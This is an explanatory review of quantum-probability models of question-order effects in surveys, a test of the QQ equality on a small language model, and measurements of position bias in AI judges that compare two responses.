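The simplest quantum model, with a single axis for each answer, must also satisfy the Grand Reciprocity equations of Boyer-Kassem and colleagues. One of these equations requires four conditional probabilities to be equal:

p(B yes | A yes) = p(A yes | B yes) = p(B no | A no) = p(A no | B no).

In each conditional probability, the answer after the bar is the one the person gave first. With Clinton as A and Gore as B, the four probabilities in the Gallup poll are 92%, 74%, 62% and 89%.

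Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the equations on 72 data sets. The four quantities form six pairs, and a data set failed if the two quantities in any pair differed significantly after a conservative correction for multiple testing. Sixty-five data sets failed, and the other seven showed no significant order effect, so they gave no reason to use a quantum model.

The test is less general than Boyer-Kassem and colleagues suggest. They argue that the equations still hold for a population in which each person has different axes, because an average of equal quantities stays equal. But a survey doesn't measure that average, because people who were likely to say "yes" to A are overrepresented among those who did.

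For example, suppose half the respondents treat A and B as the same question and say "yes" to A 90% of the time. The other half have axes at 45 degrees and say "yes" to A half the time. Each person satisfies the equations exactly. But in the pooled data, "yes" follows "yes" 82% of the time and "no" follows "no" only 58% of the time. The results therefore rule out single-axis models whose axes are the same for everyone. The QQ equality doesn't have this weakness because it concerns joint shares, which average correctly.

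*Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) replies that single-axis models are only "toy" models for drawing pictures, and that the tests don't apply to the general model. This is correct, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues had already said so. They worry that extra dimensions are easy to add after a simple model has failed, so they ask modellers to say what the dimensions stand for and to derive new predictions from them. For example, if a broad answer such as "honest" combines several elementary beliefs, researchers could ask about each of those beliefs and test the equations on the answers.

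### Asking the first question again

The projection model has a more basic difficulty with repeated questions. Someone who says that Clinton is honest, and then answers a question about Gore, will presumably still say that Clinton is honest if asked again a minute later. In the model, answering the Gore question can change the answer to the Clinton question. If the Clinton and Gore axes are 45 degrees apart, the person has a 50% chance of now saying that Clinton is not honest.

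Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, proved that larger spaces don't solve the problem. They call the tendency to give the same answer again response replicability. If people always repeat their answer to A after answering B, and their answer to B after answering A, the two projections must commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. Question order then has no effect. The proof also covers a common generalization that allows imprecise measurements, because those measurements reduce to ordinary projections when answers always repeat. Busemeyer, who helped derive the QQ equality, was a coauthor.

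Their argument relied on common sense, since nobody had run the experiment. Busemeyer and Wang then ran it with 325 online participants and 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier research. Participants rated issue A on a slider from 0 to 100, rated issue B, and then rated A again. They also had to memorize three-digit numbers, a task meant to stop them from recalling their first rating. The standard deviation of a participant's rating changes across the 12 issues averaged about 10 points. It was below 3.5 for a quarter of participants and above 15 for another quarter.

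Busemeyer and Wang see these changes as support for the quantum prediction. A simpler explanation is that few people can place a slider on the same point twice. Busemeyer and Wang left out a control condition with two ratings of A and nothing in between, partly because the shorter delay would make the first rating easier to remember. They also worded the repeated question in a way that encouraged change, asking what participants thought "AT THIS MOMENT", given that they had just considered the other issue.

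They predicted more specifically that A and its repetition would be more closely correlated for issue pairs in which A and B were closely correlated. Across the 12 pairs, the correlation between these two measures was .86. Ordinary measurement error could produce the same pattern, because when people rate an issue unreliably, those ratings correlate less with all other ratings, including repeated ratings of the same issue.

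The experiment also provides little evidence about reversals of yes/no answers. In Busemeyer and Wang's own model, a rating crosses the midpoint of the scale no more than about 10% of the time. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa, 2025) describes the experiment's interpretation as still in dispute. Finding that some people change their answers would not settle the matter, because the projection model also has to account for people who show order effects and still repeat their answers.

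### Quantum models with memory

Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019) solved the problem in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* by replacing projection with quantum instruments. These are rules that specify both the chance of each answer and that answer's effect on the person's state, and they can set the two separately instead of tying them together as projection does.

In their example, answering "no" to one question always leads the person to answer "yes" to the other, and vice versa. Answers to a repeated question never change, yet the order of the questions matters. The example proves that both can be true at once, but it doesn't describe a real poll, because in it everyone gives opposite answers to the two questions.

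Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues describe a later version with three types of people, each of whom starts with a belief about A and a belief about B. The first type reports both beliefs unchanged. The second changes the belief about the second question, if necessary, so that the two answers differ. The third changes it so that they match. All three types repeat the first answer if they hear the first question again.

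This version satisfies the QQ equality because changing the order never changes whether a person's two answers match. The first type gives the same answers in either order, the second type always gives different answers to the two questions, and the third always gives matching ones. The model can also produce the pattern that repetition could not, in which each question's "yes" rate is higher when it comes second. This happens if enough people of the second type believe "no" on both questions, since they will say "no" to whichever question comes first and "yes" to the other.

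However, very little of this is distinctively quantum. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in the model starts with a clear belief and that no one's state is ever a superposition, a quantum blend of several states. A table of respondent types with ordinary percentages would give the same predictions. The settled-opinion model of the Clinton–Gore poll is a special case, in which one-third of respondents make their answers match and the rest report their beliefs.

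They also discuss a second model, which keeps projection and adds a memory of earlier answers. When a question is repeated, some people judge it afresh and may change their minds, while others recall their earlier answer and repeat it. This is psychologically plausible, and it preserves the original derivation of the equality for the first two answers. But memory now explains the consistent answers, and an ordinary model could include memory just as easily. The same paper notes that there is "very scant evidence" even for the usual assumption that people repeat an answer when asked the same question twice in a row.

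Instruments also weaken the original argument for the quantum approach. Fuyama and colleagues recommend a class of instruments for modelling human judgment and note that models in this class can satisfy or violate the QQ equality. They welcome this flexibility because data on how readers perceive literature violate the equality, which rules out projection for those data. Instruments can combine order effects with stable answers, which projection can't, but they don't share its general prediction that q = 0. A modeller who chooses an instrument because it gives q = 0 is in the same position as one who chooses a Markov model for that reason.

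### When repetition breaks the equality

If many mechanisms can satisfy the equality, it helps to know which ones do so reliably. Kang calls a mechanism robust if q stays at zero over a range of "yes" rates, not just at a few specific values. Projection is robust, and so is repetition with a constant r.

Another result concerns mechanisms in which the chance of switching from one answer to the other doesn't depend on the "yes" rates. These mechanisms are robust only if that chance is the same in both directions ("yes" to "no" and "no" to "yes") and in both question orders. Kang also reports that Wang and colleagues found that a model in which people anchor on the first answer and adjust satisfies the equality only if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

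The repetition model breaks the equality when people repeat some answers more readily than others. Suppose they repeat a "yes" with probability r_y and a "no" with probability r_n, in both orders. Kang shows that

q = (r_n − r_y)(u − v).

People who lean towards "yes" on A and "no" on B tend to answer "yes" first in the order AB and "no" first in the order BA. If a first "yes" is more likely to be repeated than a first "no", more of these people give matching answers in the order AB. People with the opposite leanings give matching answers more often in the order BA, and the two effects cancel if as many people lean towards "yes" on A as on B.

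If people repeated "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, q would be about .045 at the first-position rates from the Clinton–Gore poll. The standard error is .028, so a poll of that size would usually fail to detect such a habit. In the 1996 racial-hostility poll, the two first-position rates were only 4.5 points apart, so q could not have exceeded .045 however much r_y and r_n differed. A 20-point difference between r_y and r_n would have produced a q of less than .01. A small q on two questions with similar "yes" rates is therefore almost no evidence that people treat "yes" and "no" alike.

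The equality is more sensitive to a difference between the two orders. If people repeat either answer with probability r_AB when A comes first and r_BA when B comes first, then

q = (r_BA − r_AB)[u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v].

For Clinton and Gore, the term in square brackets is .48, so a 20-point difference in repetition would give a q of about .10, more than three standard errors from zero.

This formula can reproduce the failure in the baseball poll, but not its other results. To match the disagreement rates, respondents would have to repeat their answer 32% of the time after the question about Rose and 62% of the time after the one about Jackson. The model then predicts that Rose's support falls by 11 points when he comes second, close to the observed 12. But it also predicts that Jackson's support rises by 6 points, when his support actually fell by 13. Something else must have lowered it, and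 the background stories that interviewers read out are an obvious candidate.

Kang also proves that the equality holds when a population mixes several mechanisms that each satisfy it, as long as the mixture is the same in both question orders. But a population can satisfy the equality even when none of its mechanisms do. For example, if half the respondents have a q of .10 and the other half have a q of −.10, the poll as a whole has a q of zero.

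### A test for contextuality

Order effects and a nonzero q can both arise because the first question directly influences the second answer. Researchers have a stricter test for whether the data contain anything more. It comes from an approach called Contextuality-by-Default, which treats the answer to A when A comes first and the answer to A when A comes second as two different variables. Kujala and Dzhafarov proved the criterion, and Kang rewrites it for two yes/no questions as

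|q| ≤ |change in A's "yes" rate| + |change in B's "yes" rate|.

Both changes are marginal order effects. If the inequality holds, the data are noncontextual. If |q| is larger than the sum, they are contextual.

If every respondent could answer in both orders without remembering the first attempt, a 5-point change in A's "yes" rate would require at least 5% of respondents to change their answer to A. The same reasoning applies to B. A respondent can move between agreement and disagreement only by changing one of the two answers. So if no more people change than the "yes" rates require, the disagreement rate can't change by more than the sum of the two marginal effects. A larger q would mean that additional people had changed their answers in opposite directions, so their changes cancelled out in the "yes" rates.

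In the Clinton–Gore poll, |q| is .003 and the limit is .053 + .095 = .148. In the baseball poll, |q| is .151 and the limit is .123 + .127 = .250. Because |q| is below the limit in both, both polls are noncontextual, even though the baseball poll violates the QQ equality. The criterion doesn't identify what caused the order effects, but it shows that direct influence of one question on the other would be enough to explain them.

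Any data that satisfy the QQ equality exactly also pass this test, since |q| is then zero and the limit can't be negative. The regularity that Wang and colleagues presented as evidence of quantum judgment therefore rules out contextuality, which in physics is one of the clearest signs that a classical description has failed.

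## Do language models satisfy the QQ equality?

In the only published test, a language model violated the QQ equality on 13 of 18 question pairs. Eleven of those violations were larger than the one in the baseball poll. But the model gave nearly all its answers with almost complete certainty, and the equality is a much weaker test of such answers than of poll responses.

Kang ran the test in July 2026 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. It is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results may not carry over to them.

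### From a poll to a conversation

Kang used the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), instead of counting many people's answers as a pollster would.

Kang asked the first question, told the model to reply with a single letter or word, and recorded the probability of each permitted reply. Kang then wrote one of those replies into the conversation as if the model had given it, asked the second question, and recorded the probabilities again. Kang did the same with the other first reply, then repeated the whole procedure with the questions in the opposite order. If the model gives "yes" a 70% chance on the first question and, after a "yes", gives "no" a 20% chance on the second, the chance of "yes" followed by "no" is .70 × .20 = .14. Doing the same calculation for the other combinations gives the joint probabilities that the equality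 needs.

Ten of the 18 question pairs came from real surveys, including the Clinton–Gore poll and the 1996 poll on racial hostility. Another three were survey pairs with the names changed, for example from Clinton and Gore to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorized published results. Kang wrote the last five, one of which asks whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

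For the first 13 pairs, the model answered "A" or "B", and each question came with a key such as "A = A few, B = Many". Kang ran every pair with both versions of the key and averaged the results, because a model may choose one letter more often regardless of what it stands for. The five new pairs used "Yes" and "No" instead of letters.

Kang counted the equality as satisfied if q was within ±0.02. This range was set in advance and was wide enough to cover simulations by Wang and colleagues in which people only partly revised their opinions and q stayed below 0.015. A poll the size of Clinton–Gore has too much sampling error for such a strict test, but probabilities read directly from a model have none.

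### Thirteen violations

The table shows six of the 18 pairs. The "total order effect" is the sum of the two marginal order effects, ignoring their signs.

| Questions A and B | q, first key | q, second key | q, average | Total order effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore honest | −.560 | .924 | .182 | .742 | violated |
| Blair, Brown honest | .363 | .000 | .182 | .804 | violated |
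| Whites dislike blacks, blacks dislike whites | .000 | .003 | .001 | .406 | satisfied |
| Affirmative action for minorities, for women | .000 | .011 | .005 | .006 | satisfied |
| Survey pair s1-07 | .000 | .000 | .000 | .774 | satisfied |
| Interview for candidate K, for candidate L | – | – | .562 | .562 | violated |

Three of the five pairs that satisfied the equality did so trivially, because their total order effect was below one percentage point. The other two were the racial-hostility pair and s1-07. On racial hostility, the model agrees with the human poll only superficially. Both rates rose in the poll when their question came second, but in the model one rose and the other fell, and nearly all of the model's change came from one version of the key.

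Pair s1-07 has large order effects but a q of zero. When A came first, the model had a 38.7% chance of saying "yes" to both questions and otherwise said "no" to both. When B came first, it always said "no" to both. The "yes" rate for each question therefore differed by 38.7 percentage points between the two orders. The two answers always matched in both orders, so q is zero.

We would expect these results from a respondent who always repeats the first answer. In the repetition model with r = 1, first-position "yes" rates of .387 for A and 0 for B produce exactly these shifts.

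The projection model cannot produce these results, even though they satisfy the QQ equality, its best-known prediction. If the chance of "yes" to B is zero when B comes first, the belief arrow is perpendicular to every "yes to B" direction. If "yes" to A always leads to "yes" to B, the arrow's shadow on "yes to A" must lie along one of those directions. An arrow casts no shadow on a direction perpendicular to it, so the chance of "yes" to A would also have to be zero, but it is 38.7%.

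For the Clinton–Gore pair, the model violated the QQ equality in opposite directions under the two keys. With one key, its answers about the two men differed 56 percentage points less often in the order AB than in the order BA. With the other key, they differed 92 points more often. Averaging the two gives q = .182, which suggests only a moderate violation and describes neither condition. In the human poll, q was −.003.

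Swapping the letters changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs that used them. On eight of the 13, it changed q or the total order effect by more than 0.3. The questions about Clinton's and Gore's honesty are the same under both keys, so an experimenter who used only one key would have mistaken an effect of the letters for an effect of the questions.

Kang also applied the contextuality test to the averaged results. The test classed 16 pairs as noncontextual and none as contextual. The other two were too close to the limit to classify.

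### Why near-certain answers make a weak test

Kang calls a pair saturated when more than half of its recorded probabilities put over 99% on one answer. By that standard, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, and all 18 were with a threshold of 95%.

If a respondent's answers are completely certain, the two answers in each order either always match or always differ, so the disagreement rate is 0 or 1, and q can only be −1, 0 or 1. If changing the order changes exactly one of the two answers, a matching pair becomes a differing pair or the reverse, and the equality fails by the maximum amount. If it changes both answers or neither, the equality holds exactly.

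In a poll, q = 0 means that many changes in individual answers balance out to within a few percentage points. For a single respondent whose answers are fixed, there are 16 possible combinations of answers across the two orders. Eight of them satisfy the equality, so a combination chosen at random would satisfy it half the time.

Saturation also undermines the equality as a test of projection. If each question gets a certain answer when asked first, the belief arrow lies in one of the answer spaces for A and one for B, so neither question can move it, and projection predicts no order effect. For a respondent whose answers are all certain, changing both when the order is reversed refutes the model as clearly as changing one, but only changing one violates the equality.

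The contextuality result is equally uninformative. If a respondent answers with certainty and has a q of 1 or −1, it must have changed an answer when the question order changed, so its total order effect is also at least 1. It can therefore reach the limit for contextuality but never exceed it. This explains why many of Kang's pairs lie almost exactly on the limit.

The model's output still violates the equality, and Kang ruled out some simple technical errors. The permitted replies together received about 99.99998% of the probability. In spot checks, Kang also had the model write out its answers, collecting 200 accepted pairs for each question order. The results agreed with the recorded probabilities.

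### Asking for an average American

Kang tried to get more varied answers by telling the model to reply as "an average adult American survey respondent" in the year of the original poll. Of the eight pairs with a fixed year, seven stayed saturated and six violated the equality. Individual results changed a great deal. On one pair from 1979, q went from −.01 to −1.00.

Saturation may be a reasonable response to this instruction. If 57% of Americans in 1997 thought Clinton was honest, the typical American thought so, and "yes" is always the best single answer. A model that followed the instruction perfectly could therefore give "yes" a probability of 99%, even if it could also report the 57% figure correctly.

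In principle, a prompt that asks a model to answer as a random person avoids this problem. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, told 22 open-weight models, including Kang's, to answer an opinion survey as "a randomly selected adult". When Kang's model answered each question separately, it put at least 99% of the probability on one answer in 1,575 of 1,800 cases. Some of that certainty is appropriate, since few adults would deny that a shark is dangerous. But the list also included whether most lawyers are honest and whether chess is a sport, and a random sample of adults would split on those questions.

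Saturation is common in other models too. Across Armstrong's 19 instruction-tuned models, 67% of cases reached the 99% threshold. The two smallest models, with about half a billion parameters each, never reached it. But saturation did not always increase with size. The share was 91% for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 49% for one with 32 billion.

### What causes the certainty?

Kang lists several possible causes and notes that the experiment can't separate them. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may reward committed answers. Earlier research found that training on human preferences reduces the diversity of a model's output and can make its stated probabilities less accurate. The model may also have a built-in bias toward one of the letters. Or it may strongly favor one answer for its content on some questions, in which case it should give the same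 answer in any format.

A fourth possibility is that the calculation affected the result. Kang divides the probability of each permitted reply by the total for both, which exaggerates the gap between them if other replies have most of the probability. That can't have mattered here, because other replies had almost none.

Researchers could separate the remaining causes by giving a model the same questions before and after its assistant training, using several answer formats. The format matters because, as Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, "no" in a yes/no question is a verdict, a particular word and usually the last option printed. A model may choose it for any combination of these reasons.

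Certainty doesn't by itself make a model sensitive to order. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked several newer models each question 33 times, 21 times with the answer options in one order and 12 times in the other. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same. Models like these would satisfy the QQ equality trivially if the order of questions had as little effect on their answers as the order of options, but the experiment did not test question order.

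### One model is not a population

Even a model with less extreme probabilities would not be equivalent to a sample of people, because it could match the percentage of "yes" answers to each question without matching how often a person's two answers differ. Suppose 60 out of 100 people trust both Clinton and Gore, and the other 40 trust neither. Each man gets 60% "yes", and nobody gives different answers about the two. If one respondent instead decides each answer separately, with a 60% chance of "yes" each time, the "yes" rates are the same, but the two answers differ 48% of the time.

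Running the same model a thousand times doesn't help, because each run draws from the same probabilities. Kang suggests that an ensemble of personas or different models would resemble a population more closely, since its members could hold different opinions.

Unlike a poll respondent, a persona can answer in both orders, each in a new conversation, so researchers could also calculate q separately for each member of an ensemble.

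Pooling an ensemble's results can hide opposite violations of the QQ equality, because they cancel. If 62% of an ensemble behaved like Kang's model with the first Clinton–Gore key (q = −.560) and 38% like the model with the second (q = .924), the pooled q would be almost zero. Kang therefore recommends reporting the separate results next to the pooled one, along with how the researchers chose the members and their weights.

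The same problem occurs in tests for social bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads two sentences about a social group and answers whether the first is more stereotypical. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1.00 when the stereotypical sentence comes first and 0.00 when it comes second. Its average of 0.50 looks neutral, although its answers don't depend on the content.

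Building an ensemble also doesn't guarantee realistic variety. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can make the overall distribution of answers less realistic, so researchers who improve each persona separately could end up with a worse simulation of the population.

### Order effects in simulated surveys

Evidence from other surveys supports Kang's finding that order affects models' responses, but most of it concerns the order of the answer options rather than the order of the questions. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, to nine models. It repeated each question 25 times in its original form and in 11 altered versions, one of which reversed the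 list of answers. All nine models favoured the last answer on the list, to varying degrees. Kang cites a later version of the paper, which tested 18 models and found the same tendency in almost all of them.

This is an effect of option order, not question order, but it shows why Kang had to swap the letters. In a test of question order, a preference for a letter or a place on the list can look like one question influencing the other.

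Rupprecht and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent and robust. After the wording or layout changed, the two largest in many cases produced exactly the same distribution of answers for over half of the questions. The smallest did so for fewer than 5%. Some of this robustness may be saturation, because two sets of 25 answers are far more likely to match exactly when all 50 answers are the same than when each set is a mixture.

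A useful QQ test also needs answers that depend on what the question asks, as well as varying. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models questions from a US census survey. The models leaned towards whichever answer had the label "A". When the researchers randomized the answer order, every model's results moved towards an even split, regardless of the question. A respondent who guesses like this passes the QQ test trivially, because two coin flips differ half the time in either order.

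A few experiments changed the order of the questions themselves. In *CAPE* (2025), rearranging a personality questionnaire substantially changed the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, but not those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) comes closest to the ensemble Kang has in mind. Up to 32% of its personas changed their answer to an item when the question order was random, compared with up to 14% when the same questionnaire was repeated. The 14% figure is a necessary baseline because some personas change their answers for reasons unrelated to order.

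People may be less sensitive than models to some of these changes, though the evidence is limited. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied whether a question about nearby affordable housing came before or after one about housing farther away. The order significantly changed the estimated effect of distance by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models. Among people, the change was 0.04 and not statistically significant. The human estimate is imprecise, and the paper did not directly test the difference between people and models.

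None of these experiments reports the joint answers that a QQ test requires, and nobody appears to have published a second QQ test on a language model by early December 2026. Armstrong came closest by writing a first answer into the conversation, as Kang did, and measuring how it changed the second, using 1,800 pairs of questions in both orders. These measurements, together with the answers to each question on its own, are enough to calculate q for 22 models, but Armstrong did not calculate it.

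Armstrong's results do show that the influence of a first answer can change greatly with the prompt. When Kang's model was prompted to answer as a survey respondent, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in only 12% of cases and less likely in the rest. When the instructions called it a helpful assistant, a first "yes" made a second more likely in 81% of cases. A single repetition rate could not describe both the tendency to contradict the first answer and the tendency to follow it, and a q measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

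### Other quantum-inspired tests

Other tests for quantum-like patterns in language models have had mixed results. Kang describes an experiment that found contextuality in how models interpret pronouns, and another that found none in business software agents after accounting for direct influence. A third found contextuality on a large scale in the word probabilities of BERT, an older language model. *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026) reports that reversing the order of ambiguous words in a sentence changed how models interpreted them. The paper describes this as consistent with quantum-style measurements that don't commute, but ordinary sensitivity to word order would have the same effect.

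Even a clear finding of contextuality would not show that a model works in a quantum-like way, because a short computer program can produce the same finding. The program chooses its first answer by flipping a fair coin. If question A came first, it repeats that answer to the second question, and if B came first, it gives the opposite answer. Each question gets 50% "yes" in either position, so there are no marginal order effects. But the two answers never differ when A comes first and always differ when B does, so q equals −1, which is as contextual as the test allows. The program needs only a coin and a record of which question came first. A language model also has that record, because its input includes the whole conversation.

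## How far does the order of two responses move an AI judge, and is the shift regular?

Swapping two responses changed the verdicts of recent AI judges in 2% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the judge, the task and the instructions. A given judge with a given prompt usually favours one position. But this preference can reverse when the layout of the prompt, the quality of the responses or the list of permitted answers changes, so a single number can't describe a judge's position bias.

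### What the measures count

Suppose an experimenter shows a judge the same two responses in two separate conversations, swaps their order, and makes it choose each time. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge changes its choice, which means it picks the response shown first both times or the one shown second both times. Consistency is the share for which it chooses the same response both times. The first-position rate is the share of all verdicts that go to the response shown first. Without position bias it is 50%, because each response comes first once.

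If a judge sees each pair in both orders, it may pick the first-shown response both times on 20% of pairs and the second-shown response both times on another 20%. Its flip rate is then 40%, but its first-position rate is exactly 50%. The first-position rate differs from 50% by half the difference between those two shares, so by at most half the flip rate.

A high flip rate can come from chance rather than position bias, since a judge that tossed a coin would flip on half of all pairs. To separate the two, the experimenter also needs to measure repeat stability, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair again in the same order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports both flip rate and repeat stability for four judges that read two summaries followed by the original article. The repeats cover 50 of the study's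 200 articles.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a repeat | Verdicts that changed on a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 23.7% |

If order had no effect, the two columns would match. Order causes almost all of GPT-4o-mini's flips, but more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's flip rate is its ordinary inconsistency.

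Ties make results much harder to compare. GPT-5-mini flipped on 27.1% of pairs when it read the article first and had to pick a winner. When the instructions also allowed "Equal", its flip rate depended on how a flip was defined.

| What counts as a flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Same position twice, out of all pairs | 12.8% |
| Same position twice, out of pairs with a winner in both orders | 21.0% |
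| Same position twice, or a tie in one order only, out of all pairs | 39.2% |

Offering a tie therefore either halved the flip rate or raised it by almost half. It also changes the rate expected by chance. A judge that picked at random among "A", "B" and "tie" would fail the strictest version of the test two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if it could pick only "A" or "B".

A judge can also become consistent by calling ties instead of picking winners. In the summary study, disagreement was lowest when judges could call a tie and analyzed each summary in writing before comparing them. Using this procedure on four criteria, judges called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. The tie rate can also vary with the reasoning setting. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b returned "Equal" in 12.7% of verdicts at its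 low setting and 2.3% at its high setting.

### How large the effect is

The summary study used recent science articles from the *Guardian*. Four language models summarised each article to about a tenth of its length, which gave 1,200 pairs of summaries for each judge to read in both orders. Flip rates were 24% to 53% when judges simply had to choose the better summary. They were higher when judges had to name a winner separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. With these separate criteria, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders in 82.2% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

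Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found smaller effects in a much larger experiment, reported in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. They measured flip rates for 17 of those judges on MT-Bench, which contains open-ended chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, which contains 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. In the table, repeat stability is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and 0 for chance. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the benchmark's label.

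| Judge | Repeat stability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | .992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | .959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | .932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .935 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
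| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Mean of 17 judges | .944 | 9.9% | 17.3% | – |

Order may hardly matter on JudgeBench for the two steadiest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judged every pair of responses three times, and on average 1.4% of Claude's verdicts and 1.1% of Gemini's went against the judge's own majority. When one verdict in three differs from the other two, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so two runs in the same order would differ on about 2.8% of response pairs for Claude and 2.2% for Gemini. Both judges changed their verdicts slightly less often than that when the order was swapped.

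Norman and colleagues use the term "consistency–bias paradox" for judges that almost always give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated, yet favour a position. Their examples are Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the flip rates support them. Qwen changed its verdict on nearly a fifth of MT-Bench pairs when the two responses were swapped, but almost never when the same order was repeated. A team that checked only repeat stability would have ranked Qwen as the most reliable of the 17 judges.

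Their separate position-bias score is harder to trust than the flip rates. They define it as the distance between the share of verdicts for the first response and 50%, and give .192 for Qwen. In a forced choice, the score couldn't exceed half the flip rate, or about .095 for Qwen. Nine of the 17 judges exceed that limit. MT-Bench allows ties, which may explain this. If the score counts a tie as a verdict that the first response didn't win, an unbiased judge that ties on 38% of pairs gets a score of .19.

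Newer judges were not always steadier. GPT-5.4 flipped more often on MT-Bench than GPT-4.1, which is a year older (11.4% against 7.8%). Norman and colleagues had predicted low bias in three models built to reason before answering, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met their threshold. They suppressed the models' built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so the result is weak evidence of how those models behave in normal use.

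Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look far less stable on another task. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed them and six other judges two copies of an answer that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly, and could declare a tie. After a swap, they gave inconsistent answers 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were therefore each inconsistent at least six times as often as they had flipped on MT-Bench.

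Part of that gap comes from the task, since moving one advertisement changes an answer very little. Part may come from the prompt, which told judges to choose "tie" whenever they were uncertain, so they had many chances to call a tie in one order but not the other. The eight judges also included Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest in any of these experiments. Norman and colleagues put the flip rates in earlier research at 25% to 50%. The 10% average on MT-Bench looks like a large improvement, but the 31% on advertisements falls within that range, and neither experiment repeated the earlier tests.

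### The constant-shift model

The simplest regular form of position bias adds the same amount to every comparison:

log-odds of choosing the first response = r_first − r_second + b.

A positive b favours the first position, and a negative b favours the second. The table shows the results when b = ln 2, which means that coming first doubles a response's odds.

| A's winning rate without position bias | A wins when first | A wins when second | First position twice | Second position twice | Flip rate | Flip rate if b = 0 |
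|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 85.7% | 60.0% | 34.3% | 8.6% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 81.8% | 17.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Flips become rare as the gap grows, which is the model's first prediction. The last two columns also show that the flip rate is a poor measure of b when verdicts are noisy, since doubling the odds of the first response adds at most about six points here.

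The second prediction is more exact. In every row, "first twice" is four times as common as "second twice". With A first, the odds of choosing the first position are e^(g + b), where g is A's reward minus B's. With B first, they are e^(−g + b). If the two verdicts are independent, the chance of "first twice" divided by the chance of "second twice" is the product of these odds:

e^(g + b) × e^(−g + b) = e^(2b).

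The gap cancels out, so if b is constant, the ratio must be the same whether the pair is close or lopsided and whether the responses are good or bad. Half the ratio's natural logarithm estimates b, even when we don't know which response is better.

This result also holds in the usual extensions of the model that allow ties. Ai and colleagues use one such extension, with a constant order term, to estimate which advertisement placements people and judges prefer. In this extension, a tie is most likely when the position shift cancels the reward gap, rather than when the responses are equally good. Suppose A's reward is higher than B's by exactly b, the size of the shift. The shift cancels this lead when A is second, so the judge often calls a tie, but adds to it when A is first, so the judge tends to choose A. A tie in only one order can therefore come from a regular shift and a moderate difference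 in quality.

### Do flips concentrate on close pairs?

Norman and colleagues' results fit the first prediction. Across their 17 judges, accuracy and flip rate on JudgeBench correlate at about −.9. Judges that can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one rarely change their verdict when the order is swapped. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a judge that flips on a pair must be wrong in one of the two orders. But GPT-4o-mini's 38% flip rate would still allow an average accuracy of up to 81%, and it reached only 68%, so it was also wrong on many pairs where its verdict stayed the same.

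The summary study seems to conflict with this. Its pairs that flipped were barely more similar than those that did not, averaging .876 and .868 on a measure of similarity in meaning that has a maximum of 1. In three of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the flipped pairs were less similar. A second measure, which compares who did what to whom in each summary, separated the two groups no better.

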